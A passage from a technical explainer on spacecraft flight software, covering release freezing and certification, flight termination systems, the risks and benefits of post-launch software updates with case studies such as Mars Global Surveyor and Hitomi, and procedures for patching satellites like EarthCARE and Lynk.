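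Certifying a learned system at Level A remains a research question. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) builds a safety argument for a hypothetical learned system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. It uses Overarching Properties, an alternative to a long list of objectives. Under these, a developer has to argue that the specification captures what people need, that the system meets it, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. The report is for information and doesn't approve any such system.

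### Freezing a release

To identify a release, the team has to record the version number, the compiler and its settings, every library, and the initial value of each parameter. The version number alone isn't enough because the same source code can produce different programs if the compiler or a library changes. For a learned component, the team also has to record the weights, the version of the training data, and the program that converted the weights for flight.

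Ideally, the team then rebuilds the release from its archive on a clean computer and checks that the result is identical to the tested program. DeepSpace-2's flight computers run NixOS, an operating system that lets engineers declare all of a program's dependencies in advance. Gialich prefers this to complicated build scripts, and it should make an old release easier to reproduce.

**Hashes and signatures.** A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. If one bit of the file changes, a good hash function will almost certainly give a completely different result. Engineers can therefore check that the software on the spacecraft is the release they tested by comparing the two hashes. A matching hash doesn't show who approved the release, so the person responsible signs the hash with a secret key, and the spacecraft or the loading equipment checks the signature with the matching public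 key. Neither check shows that the software works.

A network's hash has to come from the version that will fly, because converting the network for the flight computer can change its weights. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and conversion leaves only 256 possible values, a weight of 0.12 becomes about 0.117. One such change rarely matters, but a network like InnoCube's has 11,000 weights. EASA's guidance requires the team to show that conversion hasn't degraded the model. If the team later changes the computer, it has to work out which evidence is still valid.

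Almost every large program flies with known defects. In aviation, the team lists each one as an open problem report, with its effects and the reason for accepting it. Leaving a wrong label in a maintenance log may be safer than fixing it, because the fix creates a new release and might break something else. Accepting a fault that can disable the only radio is much harder to justify. Reviewers should also consider the defects together, since two that are harmless on their own may cause harm in combination.

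This system works less well for learned models. A network that misses 2 per cent of boulders doesn't have a bug that an engineer can find and list. SAE and EUROCAE's presentation treats a deployed model like other software, which is either qualified (with or without open problems) or not qualified. The performance requirement therefore has to include the 2 per cent miss rate, and the rest of the lander has to tolerate it.

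Operators often need to adjust some settings after the freeze, such as a heater's temperature or a battery threshold. The team should list each setting with its permitted range, and test values throughout that range as well as the default. Ten settings with a low, a default and a high value each have 59,049 combinations, which a large software-only campaign can cover but a single hardware rig can't. NPR 7150.2D requires acceptance tests for any data or rules that operators load or send up if they affect the software's behaviour. If a setting can switch on untested code, the team should scrutinise the setting as closely as the code.

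After the freeze, a change normally needs approval from a control board that includes engineers, operators and safety staff. The board decides whether to fix a problem, avoid it by changing a procedure, or accept it. It also has to consider changes outside the code, such as ispace's new landing site. Jacklin writes that strict retesting sometimes leads teams to drop a missing requirement they discover late, even though performance suffers, because meeting it would mean repeating all the verification. Teams are more likely to do this when the schedule has no time for a second round of tests.

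The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space, publishes model requirements that projects can adopt. The requirements include a formally reviewed baseline, an inventory that matches the spacecraft about to launch, and approval by both a control board and a second person for every change to the spacecraft's configuration. Operators must also confirm that the spacecraft in orbit matches the baseline. These checks protect well against loading the wrong file, but they would not detect a wrong valve map that the board had approved.

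### Rockets that can destroy themselves

Most large rockets have a flight termination system that can end the flight if the rocket heads towards people. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground watched the rocket's track and could send a radio command to destroy it. An autonomous system makes this decision on board, using satellite navigation, inertial sensors and rules that engineers loaded before launch. SpaceX's Falcon 9 first relied on one in February 2017.

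These systems are a good test of the freeze procedure because nobody can correct their rules during the few minutes of flight. NASA and the US military developed a common core program for them, which companies connect to their own hardware. The core can stay the same for many launches, but the boundaries and limits go into a separate file for each mission, so a team with thoroughly tested code can still load a bad rule.

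Analysts first simulate normal flights, with variations in thrust, weight and wind. They then simulate failures, such as an engine that jams at its maximum angle and sends the rocket into a sharp turn, and calculate where the debris would land. The rules for ending a flight must stop dangerous flights early enough without destroying a rocket that is flying normally.

One common rule uses the instantaneous impact point, the place where the rocket would hit the ground if its engines stopped now. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, its distance ahead of the rocket is

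d = v × (u + √(u² + 2gh)) ÷ g

where v is the horizontal speed, u the upward speed, h the height and g the acceleration due to gravity. At a height of 10 kilometres, with an upward speed of 300 metres per second and a horizontal speed of 200, the rocket would land 17.0 kilometres ahead. If the safety boundary is 20 kilometres ahead, the flight continues. At a horizontal speed of 240 metres per second the distance is 20.4 kilometres, and the system ends the flight. Real systems use more accurate models, and analysts place the boundary far enough from people to allow for spreading debris and the delay before the rocket breaks up.

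Other rules limit measured values or require the rocket to pass through a "gate" before it may continue over a populated area. A timer limits how long the system can wait for lost navigation data to return. If a failing rocket could reach a boundary within 8 seconds, for example, the system can't wait 10.

A company launching commercially from the United States needs a licence from the FAA under Part 450 of its regulations. The launch site's safety office may also have to approve the rules for terminating a flight. Engineers can play simulated flights into the real termination unit and check that it acts on every dangerous flight and no normal ones. Part 450 requires the company to specify the content of each released version of safety-related software, and nobody may approve their own work. Once the mission file has passed, engineers load it, read it back and compare it with the approved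 copy. Changing a boundary creates a new file, which must go through the checks again.

Part 450 requires the termination system to have a design reliability of 99.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence where a failure could do the most harm. Under the zero-failure rule, that would require 2,995 successful tests, which is impractical when each test destroys a rocket, so companies combine tests of the parts with analysis and redundancy. If two units each have a 3 per cent chance of a hardware failure, and the failures are independent, both will fail only 0.09 per cent of the time, but redundancy doesn't protect against a faulty rule that both units share.

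A safety system can follow its rules and still produce a bad result. In March 2024, the Japanese company Space One's first Kairos rocket destroyed itself about five seconds after lift-off, although the company found no fault in the rocket or its safety system. The solid motor had produced slightly less thrust than predicted, which put the rocket outside the limits for a normal flight. Those limits were too narrow, a mistake much like using too small a dispersion in a simulation.

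In April 2023, SpaceX's Starship went out of control on its first flight with its booster, and the termination system commanded the rocket's destruction. The rocket took about 40 seconds to break up, according to Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive. A software simulation that ends when the command is sent would have recorded a success. To find the problem, engineers would have needed evidence of what the explosive charges do to a rocket of that size.

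### Who certifies a spacecraft's autonomy

No outside authority in the United States certifies the decision logic of an uncrewed commercial spacecraft the way the FAA certifies an airliner's software. A launch licence covers the rocket. The FAA also reviews the payload, including its hazardous materials and planned operations, for dangers to public safety, national security and the country's international obligations. It does not require proof that the spacecraft will make good decisions after separation. For Autonomy-1, the government will therefore scrutinise the software that can destroy the Nova rocket far more closely than it scrutinises Solo.

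The FAA's safety rules apply again if a spacecraft is meant to survive its return to Earth, because that requires a re-entry licence. Between launch and re-entry, other agencies regulate particular activities. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses a commercial satellite's radio and reviews the operator's plan for avoiding collisions and disposing of the satellite. The Commerce Department licenses private satellites that photograph the Earth. An agency may see what a company expects its autonomous software to achieve, such as reliable disposal, without examining the software itself.

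Even a spacecraft meant to fly without commands may need a command receiver, because the international Radio Regulations require every space station, a term that includes satellites, to have a device that can stop its transmissions by remote command. That receiver wouldn't necessarily let operators change the software.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to authorise and continually supervise what their companies do in space, but it leaves the method to each country. French operators need authorisation to control an object in orbit, and France's space agency checks that they comply with technical rules, mainly on safety and debris. In the United States, an executive order of August 2025 told the Commerce Department to propose a way to authorise new kinds of mission that existing rules don't clearly cover. Authorising a mission is different from certifying its software, and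 the order set no standard for on-board autonomy.

In practice, the company and its customers decide how much evidence is enough. NASA can write NPR 7150.2 into a contract, and an insurer can ask for test results before it covers a mission. A company that pays for its own spacecraft may have no such customer. Gialich's account of DeepSpace-2's software describes AstroForge's own tests and mentions no outside certifier.

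There is a case for letting the company decide how much certification its software needs. If a small probe fails far from Earth, its owner bears most of the loss, and full certification could cost more than the probe. Jacklin found that makers of small satellites test their software much less than makers of large ones, partly because they can tolerate some failures. The case is weaker when a bad decision could damage other people's property, as when a spacecraft approaches their satellites or manoeuvres in a crowded orbit.

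## Whether to keep a way to change the software after launch

A company that decides for itself how much testing is enough usually also decides whether its spacecraft's software can be updated after launch. An update can save a mission from an unforeseen fault, but it can also destroy a spacecraft that was working well.

### Three positions

Updating a spacecraft's software after launch can leave the team unsure which version is running, a problem they avoid if it can run only the release they tested before launch. *Pathfinder's Mars Landing* (Manning, 2013), by the mission's chief engineer, describes the last half hour before Mars Pathfinder entered the Martian atmosphere in July 1997. Telemetry showed open valves that should have closed. Two versions of the landing software were in memory, and the engineers suspected that the computer had started the one it launched with instead of the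 better one they had uploaded during the flight. They had barely ten minutes to decide whether to order a restart, and no time to ask the spacecraft for its version number. Two of them remembered that the programmers had added the name of a colleague who had died, Jordan Kaplan, to the filler text in the new version's radio messages. They found his name in the messages, so they did not order a restart, and Pathfinder landed safely.

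A spacecraft without an update path is also harder to tamper with. It is clear who is responsible for its software, because nobody has changed it since someone approved the release. Engineers who can't fix anything later have more reason to finish the work before launch.

Hardly anyone supports launching a whole spacecraft with no way to change its software. AstroForge comes closest with its promise to send Autonomy-1 no commands, but even that leaves room for an update path. Engineers more often rule out changes to a single part, such as the boot loader on DeepSpace-2, which has to match its pre-launch version. Reeves (1997), who led Pathfinder's software team, writes in *What really happened on Mars?* that the spacecraft would have carried out a 60-day mission by itself, including deploying the rover, if its radio receiver had broken on landing.

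A team that reserves updates for emergencies keeps most of the benefit of testing before launch, because it flies the tested release unless something goes badly wrong. By then, the alternative to a hurried fix may be losing the mission. Boeing used Starliner's update path this way when it corrected the valve map hours before landing. The University of Würzburg was similarly cautious with InnoCube, dropping a software update that its experiment could do without. But an emergency is a bad time to send a first update, because the people who wrote the software may have left and the team may not have used the loader since launch.

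Teams that routinely update their software do so because almost every large program has defects at launch, and flight exposes some that simulation can't. A team that discovers something like the delay in InnoCube's reaction wheels can add it to the simulator and retrain the network, but this helps only later spacecraft unless the team can upload the result to the one already flying.

SpaceX's engineers said in 2020 that they updated the company's Starlink internet satellites about once a week. NASA designed ASTRA for repeated updates, and The Aerospace Corporation wants frequent ones for security. One of its model requirements is that missions release regression-tested security fixes at least every 90 days, although each project can choose its own interval.

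### Uploads that helped

Pathfinder's computer began to reset itself on the Martian surface. Reeves traces this to a problem called priority inversion. A low-priority task that handled weather data was holding a software lock when medium-priority tasks interrupted it. A high-priority task then needed the same lock, so it had to wait for the weather task, which was waiting for the medium-priority ones. A check that ran eight times a second found the high-priority task unfinished and reset the computer.

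The engineers had seen this fault before landing but could not make it happen again. Their tests before launch went up to the highest data rates they expected, but the real rates were higher. After the resets on Mars, they repeated the same activities in the laboratory and reproduced the fault in under 18 hours. They fixed it by switching on an option that lends a waiting task's priority to whichever task holds the lock. This changed only one stored setting, but it affected every lock of that type. The company that made the operating system analysed the side effects, and the team tested the change extensively before uploading it.

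The famous upload to Pathfinder gave the team back working time, but it probably did not save the mission. Each reset ended the spacecraft's activities for the day without losing any data it had already collected.

Voyager 1 is a better example of a rescue, although it had finished its planned tour of the planets decades earlier. In November 2023, it stopped sending readable data. JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Resumes Sending Engineering Updates to Earth* (2024) explains that a memory chip holding some of the software had failed. No single free space was big enough for the lost code, so engineers split it up, stored the sections in different places and corrected every reference to the old locations. They sent the first sections on 18 April 2024 and learned two days later that these worked. A signal took 22½ hours each way, so the team had time for at most about 84 consecutive exchanges with the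 probe in the five months after the failure.

No simulation campaign in the 1970s would have included that chip failing after 46 years. More careful programming would not have prevented the failure, because the fault was in the hardware. One reason to keep a way to update the software on a long mission is that new software can work around some parts that fail with age.

Voyager 1 stopped sending data again on 14 November 2026, though its carrier wave, the plain radio signal that normally has data encoded on it, still arrives. Contact had also dropped out for about 48 hours in October before the probe restored it unaided, and engineers were looking for a connection between the two outages, according to Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026). The project manager, Suzanne Dodd, compared the new fault to the one in 2023 and was confident of getting data back,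 as Foust (2026) reports in *Light-day journey*. Nobody has shown that the two faults have the same cause, though the symptom is the same. NASA was still working on a diagnosis on 27 November, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*. Each attempt to restore the data now takes two days and requires a team, and NASA spends about $5 million to $7 million a year to keep the two Voyagers running.

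Intuitive Machines' first Moon lander, Odysseus, came down without a working altimeter in February 2024 despite a late software upload, though it often appears on lists of missions that an upload saved. Hours before the landing, engineers found that the lander's laser rangefinders would not work because nobody had released a safety switch on them before launch. They delayed the landing by one two-hour orbit and uploaded software to take readings from an experimental NASA instrument instead. The company later found that the lander had not used those readings during its descent. Odysseus tipped over but still sent data for several days. Being able to update the software let the engineers attempt a fix, but they had too little time to test it properly.

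### Uploads that ended missions

Four spacecraft are the usual examples of missions lost through an upload. Operators sent them quite different things:

| Spacecraft | What operators sent | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viking 1 lander, 1982 | An update to battery charging, by the usual account | Code or stored data | Contact ended |
| Phobos 1, 1988 | A command with a typing error | Command | Attitude control shut down |
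| Mars Global Surveyor, 2006 | An antenna setting, written to the wrong place in memory | Parameter | The batteries ran down |
| Hitomi, 2016 | Unsuitable thruster settings | Parameter | The satellite spun until it broke up |

Mars Global Surveyor had been working for ten years when NASA lost contact with it. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of an internal review board, traces the loss to a setting for where the main antenna should point in an emergency. The orbiter kept two copies of this setting, one for each control system. In September 2005, operators updated the copies at different times and entered the number with slightly different precision. The difference had no practical effect, but a later memory readout revealed it, and in June 2006 operators tried to remove it with an upload that specified the wrong memory addresses.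 The upload damaged the antenna setting and disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn.

Nothing happened for five months, until a routine command on 2 November drove one solar panel against its stop. The fault protection software classified the panel as stuck and turned the orbiter to an emergency orientation, which exposed a battery to the Sun. When the battery overheated, the software wrongly treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and cut the charging short. The other battery could not supply the orbiter alone. Because of the damaged antenna setting, the orbiter could not report any of this to operators. Both batteries were probably empty within 12 hours.

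The upload that led to the spacecraft's loss was meant to correct a harmless discrepancy, so it added risk without any benefit. A rule that allowed updates only in emergencies would have prevented it. The board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate. Staff and budgets had also shrunk as NASA extended the mission, though the board found no direct evidence that this had caused the error. The board planned to recommend reviewing all non-routine changes to stored data more thoroughly before upload, according to JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*.

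Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray observatory, lasted less than six weeks. After launch, it extended a 6-metre structure that held some of its instruments, which changed how the satellite turned when its thrusters fired. Operators therefore updated the thruster settings on 28 February 2016, as Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite* reports. A contractor had prepared the new values. The Register (2016) reports that the change had no operational plan and that the contractor and Japan's space agency, JAXA, did not share the technical details.

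The settings did no harm until 26 March. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) describes how the control software then wrongly calculated that the satellite was rotating at 21.7 degrees per hour. The reaction wheels turned to counter this nonexistent rotation, which made the satellite spin. When the satellite went into safe mode, it fired its thrusters with the unsuitable settings and spun faster. It broke apart about six and a half hours after the trouble began.

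On both spacecraft, the bad values were in emergency logic that normal operation did not use, so weeks or months of normal operation after the upload did not test them. Refusing all changes might not have saved Hitomi, because the old thruster settings did not suit the extended structure either. But the engineers knew before launch that the structure would extend, so they could have prepared both sets of values then and run both through the simulation campaign.

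The evidence on the two older losses is weaker. JPL lost contact with the Viking 1 lander in November 1982, after more than six years on Mars, and gave up after trying for several months to restore it, according to JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded*. The usual explanation, which nobody could check because the lander never replied, is that an update to the battery charging overwrote the data the lander used to point its antenna.

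Green's *Phobos 1 and the curse of Mars* attributes the loss of the Soviet probe Phobos 1 to a typing error that turned a routine command into one that shut down attitude control. By another common account, the shutdown routine was meant for ground testing, and engineers left it in because removing it would have meant replacing the permanent memory that held it. If so, unchangeable software also contributed to the loss.

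None of the four was clearly lost to a bug in a new release of code, though Viking might have been. In the other three cases, a team with locked code could have made the same mistake. Mars Global Surveyor was lost because of values that operators wrote directly into memory, and a company that removes the means of changing code but still allows such writes keeps that risk.

### The update path as a way in

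In February 2022, on the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers got into the network that managed Viasat's satellite internet service in Europe. They sent commands that overwrote memory in tens of thousands of customers' modems, disabling them. The satellite was unharmed. The attackers had used the company's own means of managing its equipment, and an intruder in a mission control centre could try the same with a spacecraft. Viasat could post new modems to its customers, but a spacecraft's operator usually can't replace a disabled computer after launch.

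In a 2023 demonstration, ESA let security researchers attack OPS-SAT, a small satellite built for software experiments. A team from the French company Thales started with an ordinary user's access, exploited weaknesses to install its own code, and altered the images the satellite sent down. ESA could take back control at any time. The demonstration showed that an attacker can install code on a satellite this way, although OPS-SAT was an easier target than most because it existed to run other people's programs.

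The Aerospace Corporation lists many places where an attacker could interfere with an update, including the developer's computers, the ground station, and suppliers with their own access to the spacecraft. If an attacker alters the update before operators send it, the operators deliver the altered version themselves. Malicious code hidden in the memory used at start-up can survive a restart, so safe mode may not remove it.

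Even so, the same guidance says that spacecraft should be able to update their software after launch, because engineers will find security flaws that they missed. Without updates, such a flaw stays open for the rest of the mission and may even give an intruder control. If a bug in the program that reads incoming commands lets an outsider write to memory, the outsider can change the software on a supposedly locked spacecraft, while its owner has no safe way to update it.

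Removing the update path also doesn't stop an intruder from sending ordinary commands. An intruder who can command the thrusters can waste all the propellant without changing any code. An update path therefore adds less danger to a spacecraft that takes commands every day than to one meant to take none.

### A test for the decision

These arguments can be combined in a rough calculation. Let p be the chance that the mission develops a fatal defect that an update could repair, including a hardware fault that software could work around. Let r be the chance that the team repairs it in time. The team expects to send n updates, each with a chance u of ending the mission, and the update path adds a chance a of losing the mission to an intruder.

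Without an update path, the team loses the mission to such defects with probability p. With one, its chance of loss is about p × (1 − r) + n × u + a. The second figure is lower, and the path is worth keeping, if

p × r > n × u + a

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 5 per cent, r is 50 per cent, n is 4, u is 0.2 per cent and a is 0.5 per cent. The left side is then 2.5 per cent and the right side is 0.8 + 0.5, or 1.3 per cent, so the team should keep the update path.

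The same values can be used to compare emergency and routine updates. If the team updates only to repair a fatal defect, n is close to zero, because r already allows for the chance that the repair fails. The path then gains 2.5 per cent and loses 0.5. Four routine updates would lose another 0.8 per cent. To make up for that through safety alone, they would have to raise r from 50 to 66 per cent, perhaps by giving the team practice and removing defects before they do harm. Routine updates may still be worthwhile for the new abilities they bring, which the test doesn't count.

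Weekly updates would add up to 260 over five years. With the other values unchanged, the test would favour keeping the update path only if each update had less than about a 1 in 13,000 chance of ending the mission. Unlike a company with one probe, an operator with thousands of satellites can try each release on a few of them first.

The test favours the update path by assuming that p is the same with or without it. A team that can fix things later may launch with more unfinished work, which would raise p. Reeves admits that Pathfinder's team ran out of time for its lower-priority problems, including the one that later caused the resets, but defends the team's priorities. In the example, the path stops being worthwhile if having it raises p from 5 per cent to more than 7.4 per cent.

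### When there is no time to repair anything

For any defect that first appears during a landing, r is close to zero. If r is 2 per cent and the other values stay the same, the left side of the test falls to 0.1 per cent, far below 1.3, so the team should not keep an update path just to make repairs during the descent.

But most landers travel for days or months before landing, and their engineers can keep testing during that time. Pathfinder's team used the journey to make its landing software more tolerant of noise and radar outages. If the landing were the only reason to keep the update path, a team with the example's values would need at least a 26 per cent chance of finding and fixing a fatal landing defect on the way. The real chance may be lower. Hakuto-R and Schiaparelli both flew for months with faults that changing a few lines of code or values might have fixed, and neither team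 found them in time.

A team can also keep the ability to update the software during the journey and remove it before the descent. The team can then use the results of late testing, and nobody can change the software when a mistake would be hardest to correct.

### Values that would reverse the answer

If only one value in the example changes, this is how far it has to move:

| Value | In the example | The path is no longer worthwhile if it is |
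|---|---|---|
| p, chance of a fatal but repairable defect | 5% | below 2.6% |
| r, chance of repairing it in time | 50% | below 26% |
| n, number of updates | 4 | above 10 |
| u, risk of each update | 0.2% | above 0.5% |
| a, added risk of intrusion | 0.5% | above 1.7% |

Smaller changes can also reverse the answer if several values move together. With p at 4 per cent, r at 40, n at 5 and u at 0.3 per cent, the comparison becomes 1.6 per cent against 2.0. Each of these values is at least as plausible as the original, so the result depends heavily on how well the team can estimate them.

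The chance of repair, r, is the easiest to study. Operators have to notice the defect, have enough time, be able to reach the spacecraft and send a fix that works. If the chances of these are 90, 80, 90 and 80 per cent, r is about 52 per cent. Any one of them can reduce r to zero. Nobody noticed Schiaparelli's fault before the landing. Otter 24C's fault protection kept its radio off, and the fix for Odysseus did not work. Hitomi's operators had almost no time. Ground stations received its signals in three sessions totalling 38 minutes between the start of the trouble and the break-up, whereas Pathfinder's team needed most of a day just to reproduce a fault.

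A team can estimate r before launch by rehearsing repairs. One group hides 20 faults in the hardware rig, and the operators try to find and repair them through a simulated radio link with realistic delays and contact times. If they repair 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval for r runs from about 27 to 73 per cent, so its lower end is just above the 26 per cent they need. The true r is probably lower than the rehearsal result, because a rehearsal includes only faults that somebody thought of.

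Data on p are worse. NASA's *Significant Incidents In Uncrewed Missions* lists lost missions and their causes. Many were hardware failures that no upload could have permanently repaired, such as the loss of every reaction wheel on an ultraviolet telescope in 2007. Others were software faults, as on Mars Polar Lander in 1999. Calculating a rate from this list would also require a count of the missions without incidents. A company's own record is also inconclusive. If one of its last 20 spacecraft had a fatal but repairable defect, the confidence interval for p runs from about 0.1 to 25 per cent, which includes the break-even value of 2.6 per cent.

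The four losses give a numerator for u, but there is no published count of harmless uploads. By the 3/n rule, a team would need about 600 independent uploads without a loss to show that u is below 0.5 per cent, and about 1,500 to support the 0.2 per cent in the example. Sending one release to 600 satellites doesn't count as 600 independent uploads, because any mistake in it would reach all of them. The team also has to wait before it counts an upload as harmless. Mars Global Surveyor's June 2006 upload would still have seemed successful in October, but it led to the loss of the spacecraft in November.

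There is hardly any evidence for estimating *a*. No operator is publicly known to have lost a satellite to an intruder who replaced its software, but we don't know how many people have tried, and operators have reasons to keep quiet about attacks. Attackers also learn, so a decade without a known loss is weaker evidence about the next decade than it would be for a mechanical fault. The value could be negative if security updates would prevent more intrusions than the update path allows.

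The test also treats every loss as equally bad. That is reasonable for a small probe far from Earth, but an intruder who takes over a satellite that has thrusters might steer it into someone else's. If the team judges that outcome ten times as bad as losing its own satellite, it should count the 0.5 per cent risk of intrusion as 5 per cent. In the example, that alone would justify rejecting the update path, unless the team can make it much harder to break into.

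## Making a change after launch and testing it again

The risk that an update ends a mission depends largely on how the team makes the update. Suppose an orbiter's computer restarts every few days, always while it is sending pictures to Earth. Its engineers can update the software and want to fix this minor fault without losing the orbiter.

### From the fault to a tested patch

The engineers first try to reproduce the fault on a ground twin, a rig with the same flight computer, software release, settings and stored data as the orbiter. The stored data matters because some faults appear only when memory is nearly full. If the fault never appears on the twin, the engineers can't use it to test whether a patch works. Suppose the fault makes the twin restart in one attempt out of five. A single attempt without a restart is then weak evidence for the patch, because the unpatched software also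 avoids a restart four times out of five. The unpatched software would avoid a restart 14 times in a row only 4.4 per cent of the time, so 14 such attempts with the patch are reasonable evidence that it works.

Sometimes the team can avoid the fault without new code, for example by deleting pictures before the memory fills up. Waymo did something similar in two recalls in 2026. In one, its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator. Waymo tightened the cars' weather limits and updated their maps while it worked on a remedy. In the other, cars could enter closed freeway construction zones, and NHTSA records that the company first restricted freeway driving. Restricting the operating domain reduces service somewhat, but the team can do it sooner than it can write and test a fix.

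If the orbiter needs new code, the engineers write the smallest change that works, have a colleague review it, and run it on the twin with the regression tests. They should also rehearse the upload, including one that is interrupted halfway and one that ends by restoring the old version.

### Loading it and starting it

The person responsible signs the patch, as with the original release. The orbiter stores two copies of its flight software, A and B, and is running A, so operators send the patch to B. NASA's design principle for modifying flight software allows an upload to only one memory at a time, either the main or the backup. Operators must not change the other memory until the updated one has worked in operation. They must also make sure the computer isn't running the code they are replacing.

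Both memories stay write-protected until a command unlocks one. After writing to memory B, the computer calculates a checksum or hash of all of B, and operators compare it with the twin's. Reading back only the addresses in the upload is not enough, because the data there would match what operators sent even if the addresses were wrong, as they were in an upload to Mars Global Surveyor.

Loading the patch and running it should require separate commands and separate approvals. Until the second command is sent, the new version is only stored data, so the team can take a week to check it.

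Operators then order a restart from B. A small boot program chooses which copy to start. It is stored in memory that nobody can overwrite after launch, because an upload that damaged it could leave the orbiter unable to start either copy. The boot program checks B's signature and then starts B. If B fails to start after a set number of tries, such as three, the boot program starts A instead.

B might start normally but be unable to receive commands. To guard against this, the team can run B on trial, with a separate timer that restarts the computer from A unless operators confirm B in time. If the orbiter has a radio session every 12 hours, a 15-hour timer would undo a good update after one missed session, while a 40-hour timer allows for two missed sessions.

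A rollback can't recover spent propellant, and the old version may be unable to read files that the new one wrote. If both versions read their thruster settings from the same table, a bad value in that table will still be there after the rollback. An intruder could also use a rollback to restore a release with a known security flaw, so the boot program should accept only old releases that the team still approves.

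Operators leave A unchanged until B has run the patched software in the situations that the patch affects. Some of those situations, such as safe mode, may not arise for months, so the team has to trigger them on the twin.

NASA's principle also covers unintended changes. Engineers can fill unused memory with illegal instructions, so that a program triggers an alarm if it enters that memory by mistake. On the International Space Station, checksums have detected incorrect data loads in time for a safe recovery.

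The same page describes a late change that went well. As the Mars Exploration Rovers approached Mars, JPL used new data on atmospheric density to adjust the timing of the parachute release. It changed a parameter its engineers had designed to be adjustable, using a process and tools prepared for the purpose.

### EarthCARE's three patches

EarthCARE, a European and Japanese satellite for studying clouds, launched in May 2024. *On-board software maintenance operations analysis for modern LEO satellites* (Casanova-Álvarez, Rojo and colleagues, 2025) describes three patches the satellite's operators made in the first 11 months. Each of EarthCARE's two main processors has 4 megabytes of program memory in two banks, and operators can tell the computer to start from one bank while they patch the other.

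The satellite orbits so low that a ground station can command it for at most about 8 minutes at a time. Large patches take several passes because a patch is sent as a long series of commands, and the satellite's buffer has room for only a limited number of them. At the uplink's 64 kilobits per second, a full 2-megabyte bank would otherwise take just over four minutes to send, not counting overhead.

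Radiation also makes patching riskier, because memory is more likely to be accidentally corrupted while it is unlocked for writing. The ground stations are near the poles, where radiation is high, so operators want to send the patch over a pole but write it to memory elsewhere in the orbit.

The first patch, in June 2024, changed the software of the satellite's lidar. Operators sent the patch commands during a pass, checked that they had all arrived, and only then sent the timed commands to unlock and relock the memory. The satellite wrote the patch later, out of contact and away from the worst radiation. The second patch, in July, changed only 20 bytes of the main software. Writing it took at most half of the shortest pass, so operators did it while in contact with the satellite.

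The third, in April 2025, was a large change to the main software to improve the propulsion system. Only a live command can unlock the main computer's memory, though a timed one can lock it again. Operators sent the patch during the pass and unlocked the memory once all of it had arrived, and the satellite wrote the patch to memory just after contact ended. If some commands had gone missing, operators could have left the memory locked, and the satellite would have rejected the rest without harm.

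### Lynk's weekly releases

Lynk, an American company whose satellites connect directly to mobile phones, operated five satellites in 2025 and updated them all about once a week. *A Method for Rapid Autonomous Deployment of Software Updates to Satellite Constellations* (Paul, 2025) describes a largely automatic update procedure meant to work for a fleet of thousands.

Developers test each new feature in a software simulator, because there aren't enough hardware rigs for everyone. When a release is ready, a program builds it and sends it over a simulated radio link to several flatsats, one for each generation of satellite hardware. Automatic tests then check that the satellite can start, manoeuvre, communicate and run its payload. If the release passes, it runs on the flatsats for another 24 hours before an operator approves it for the fleet.

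On the satellite, the installer backs up every file it is about to replace. If a step fails or the power cuts out, the installer undoes its steps in reverse order and restores the old files. The new program must test itself and send a code to a separate checking program before a deadline. If no code arrives in time, the satellite returns to the old version without waiting for an operator.

The self-test may check only whether the program starts. If so, a program with thruster settings as unsuitable as Hitomi's would still send its code and stay installed, as long as it started properly.

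Paul also describes canary releases, in which operators first update a few satellites, often old or partly broken ones. This limits the damage from a bug that got past the flatsats, but how many bugs it catches depends on how long operators wait before updating the rest. If a bug disables a satellite once in 50 days on average, one satellite running the new release for a week has only a 13 per cent chance of revealing it. A company that updates the whole fleet every week can't wait much longer than a week.

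| | EarthCARE | Lynk |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 1 | 5 |
| Updates | 3 in 11 months | About 1 a week |
| Start of installation | Operators plan each pass | Operators or a scheduler choose a time |
| Return to the old version | Start from the other memory bank | Automatic, from backed-up files |
| Loss of one satellite | Ends the mission | Leaves four in service |

The last row accounts for much of the difference. Lynk's operators can risk one satellite to protect the others, while EarthCARE's have only one. But Lynk's record will take a long time to become strong evidence. By the 3/n rule, a year of weekly releases without losing a satellite would show only that fewer than about 6 per cent of releases cause a loss.

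### Small patches for slow links

At 1,000 bits per second, the 20 bytes of EarthCARE's second patch would take less than a fifth of a second to send, plus a little more for the addresses. A 10-megabyte program would take most of a day.

A small change to the source code can produce a large patch. If an engineer adds one instruction near the start of a program, all the code after it shifts, and every reference to the shifted code changes too. For EarthCARE's lidar software, the team prepared commands for the entire program and then removed those that covered large unchanged areas, which left out 11 areas and half a megabyte of data. The differences were so scattered that sending each one separately would have taken four times as many commands. For the big patch to the main software, the same method needed 60 per cent fewer commands than sending each difference separately.

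Casanova-Álvarez and colleagues recommend build tools that keep unchanged code in the same place from one version to the next. Another common technique is to leave the faulty function where it is, write its replacement into free memory, and overwrite the first instruction of the old function with a jump to the new one, so that no existing code moves. After many such patches, though, the program becomes hard to follow, so the team should apply each patch to the twin in the same order and compare hashes of the whole memory.

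Small patches can also repair a damaged upload. Southwest Research Institute's *Micropatch algorithm improves ground-to-spacecraft software update efficiency* (2023) describes a tool that finds the missing or wrong bytes in a file and sends only those, instead of resending the whole file as operators normally would. Some satellites have one eight-minute window every few days, so resending the whole file can delay the update by a week. The institute's engineers compared five algorithms in the laboratory and tested the best one in June 2023 on a computer aboard the International Space Station.

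### Deciding what to test again

A patch's size in bytes is a poor guide to how much to retest. Pathfinder's fix on Mars changed one stored setting but affected every lock of the same type. A new function that takes 5 milliseconds longer than the one it replaces can make an unrelated task miss its deadline.

The engineers start by listing everything that calls the changed code, uses its results, or shares memory or processor time with it. They then compare the old and new programs byte by byte. If only one constant differs, the earlier evidence about timing and memory use probably still applies, and they can concentrate on tests where that constant matters. This comparison is useful only if building the same source code twice gives the same program.

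| Change | Earlier evidence that usually survives | What to repeat |
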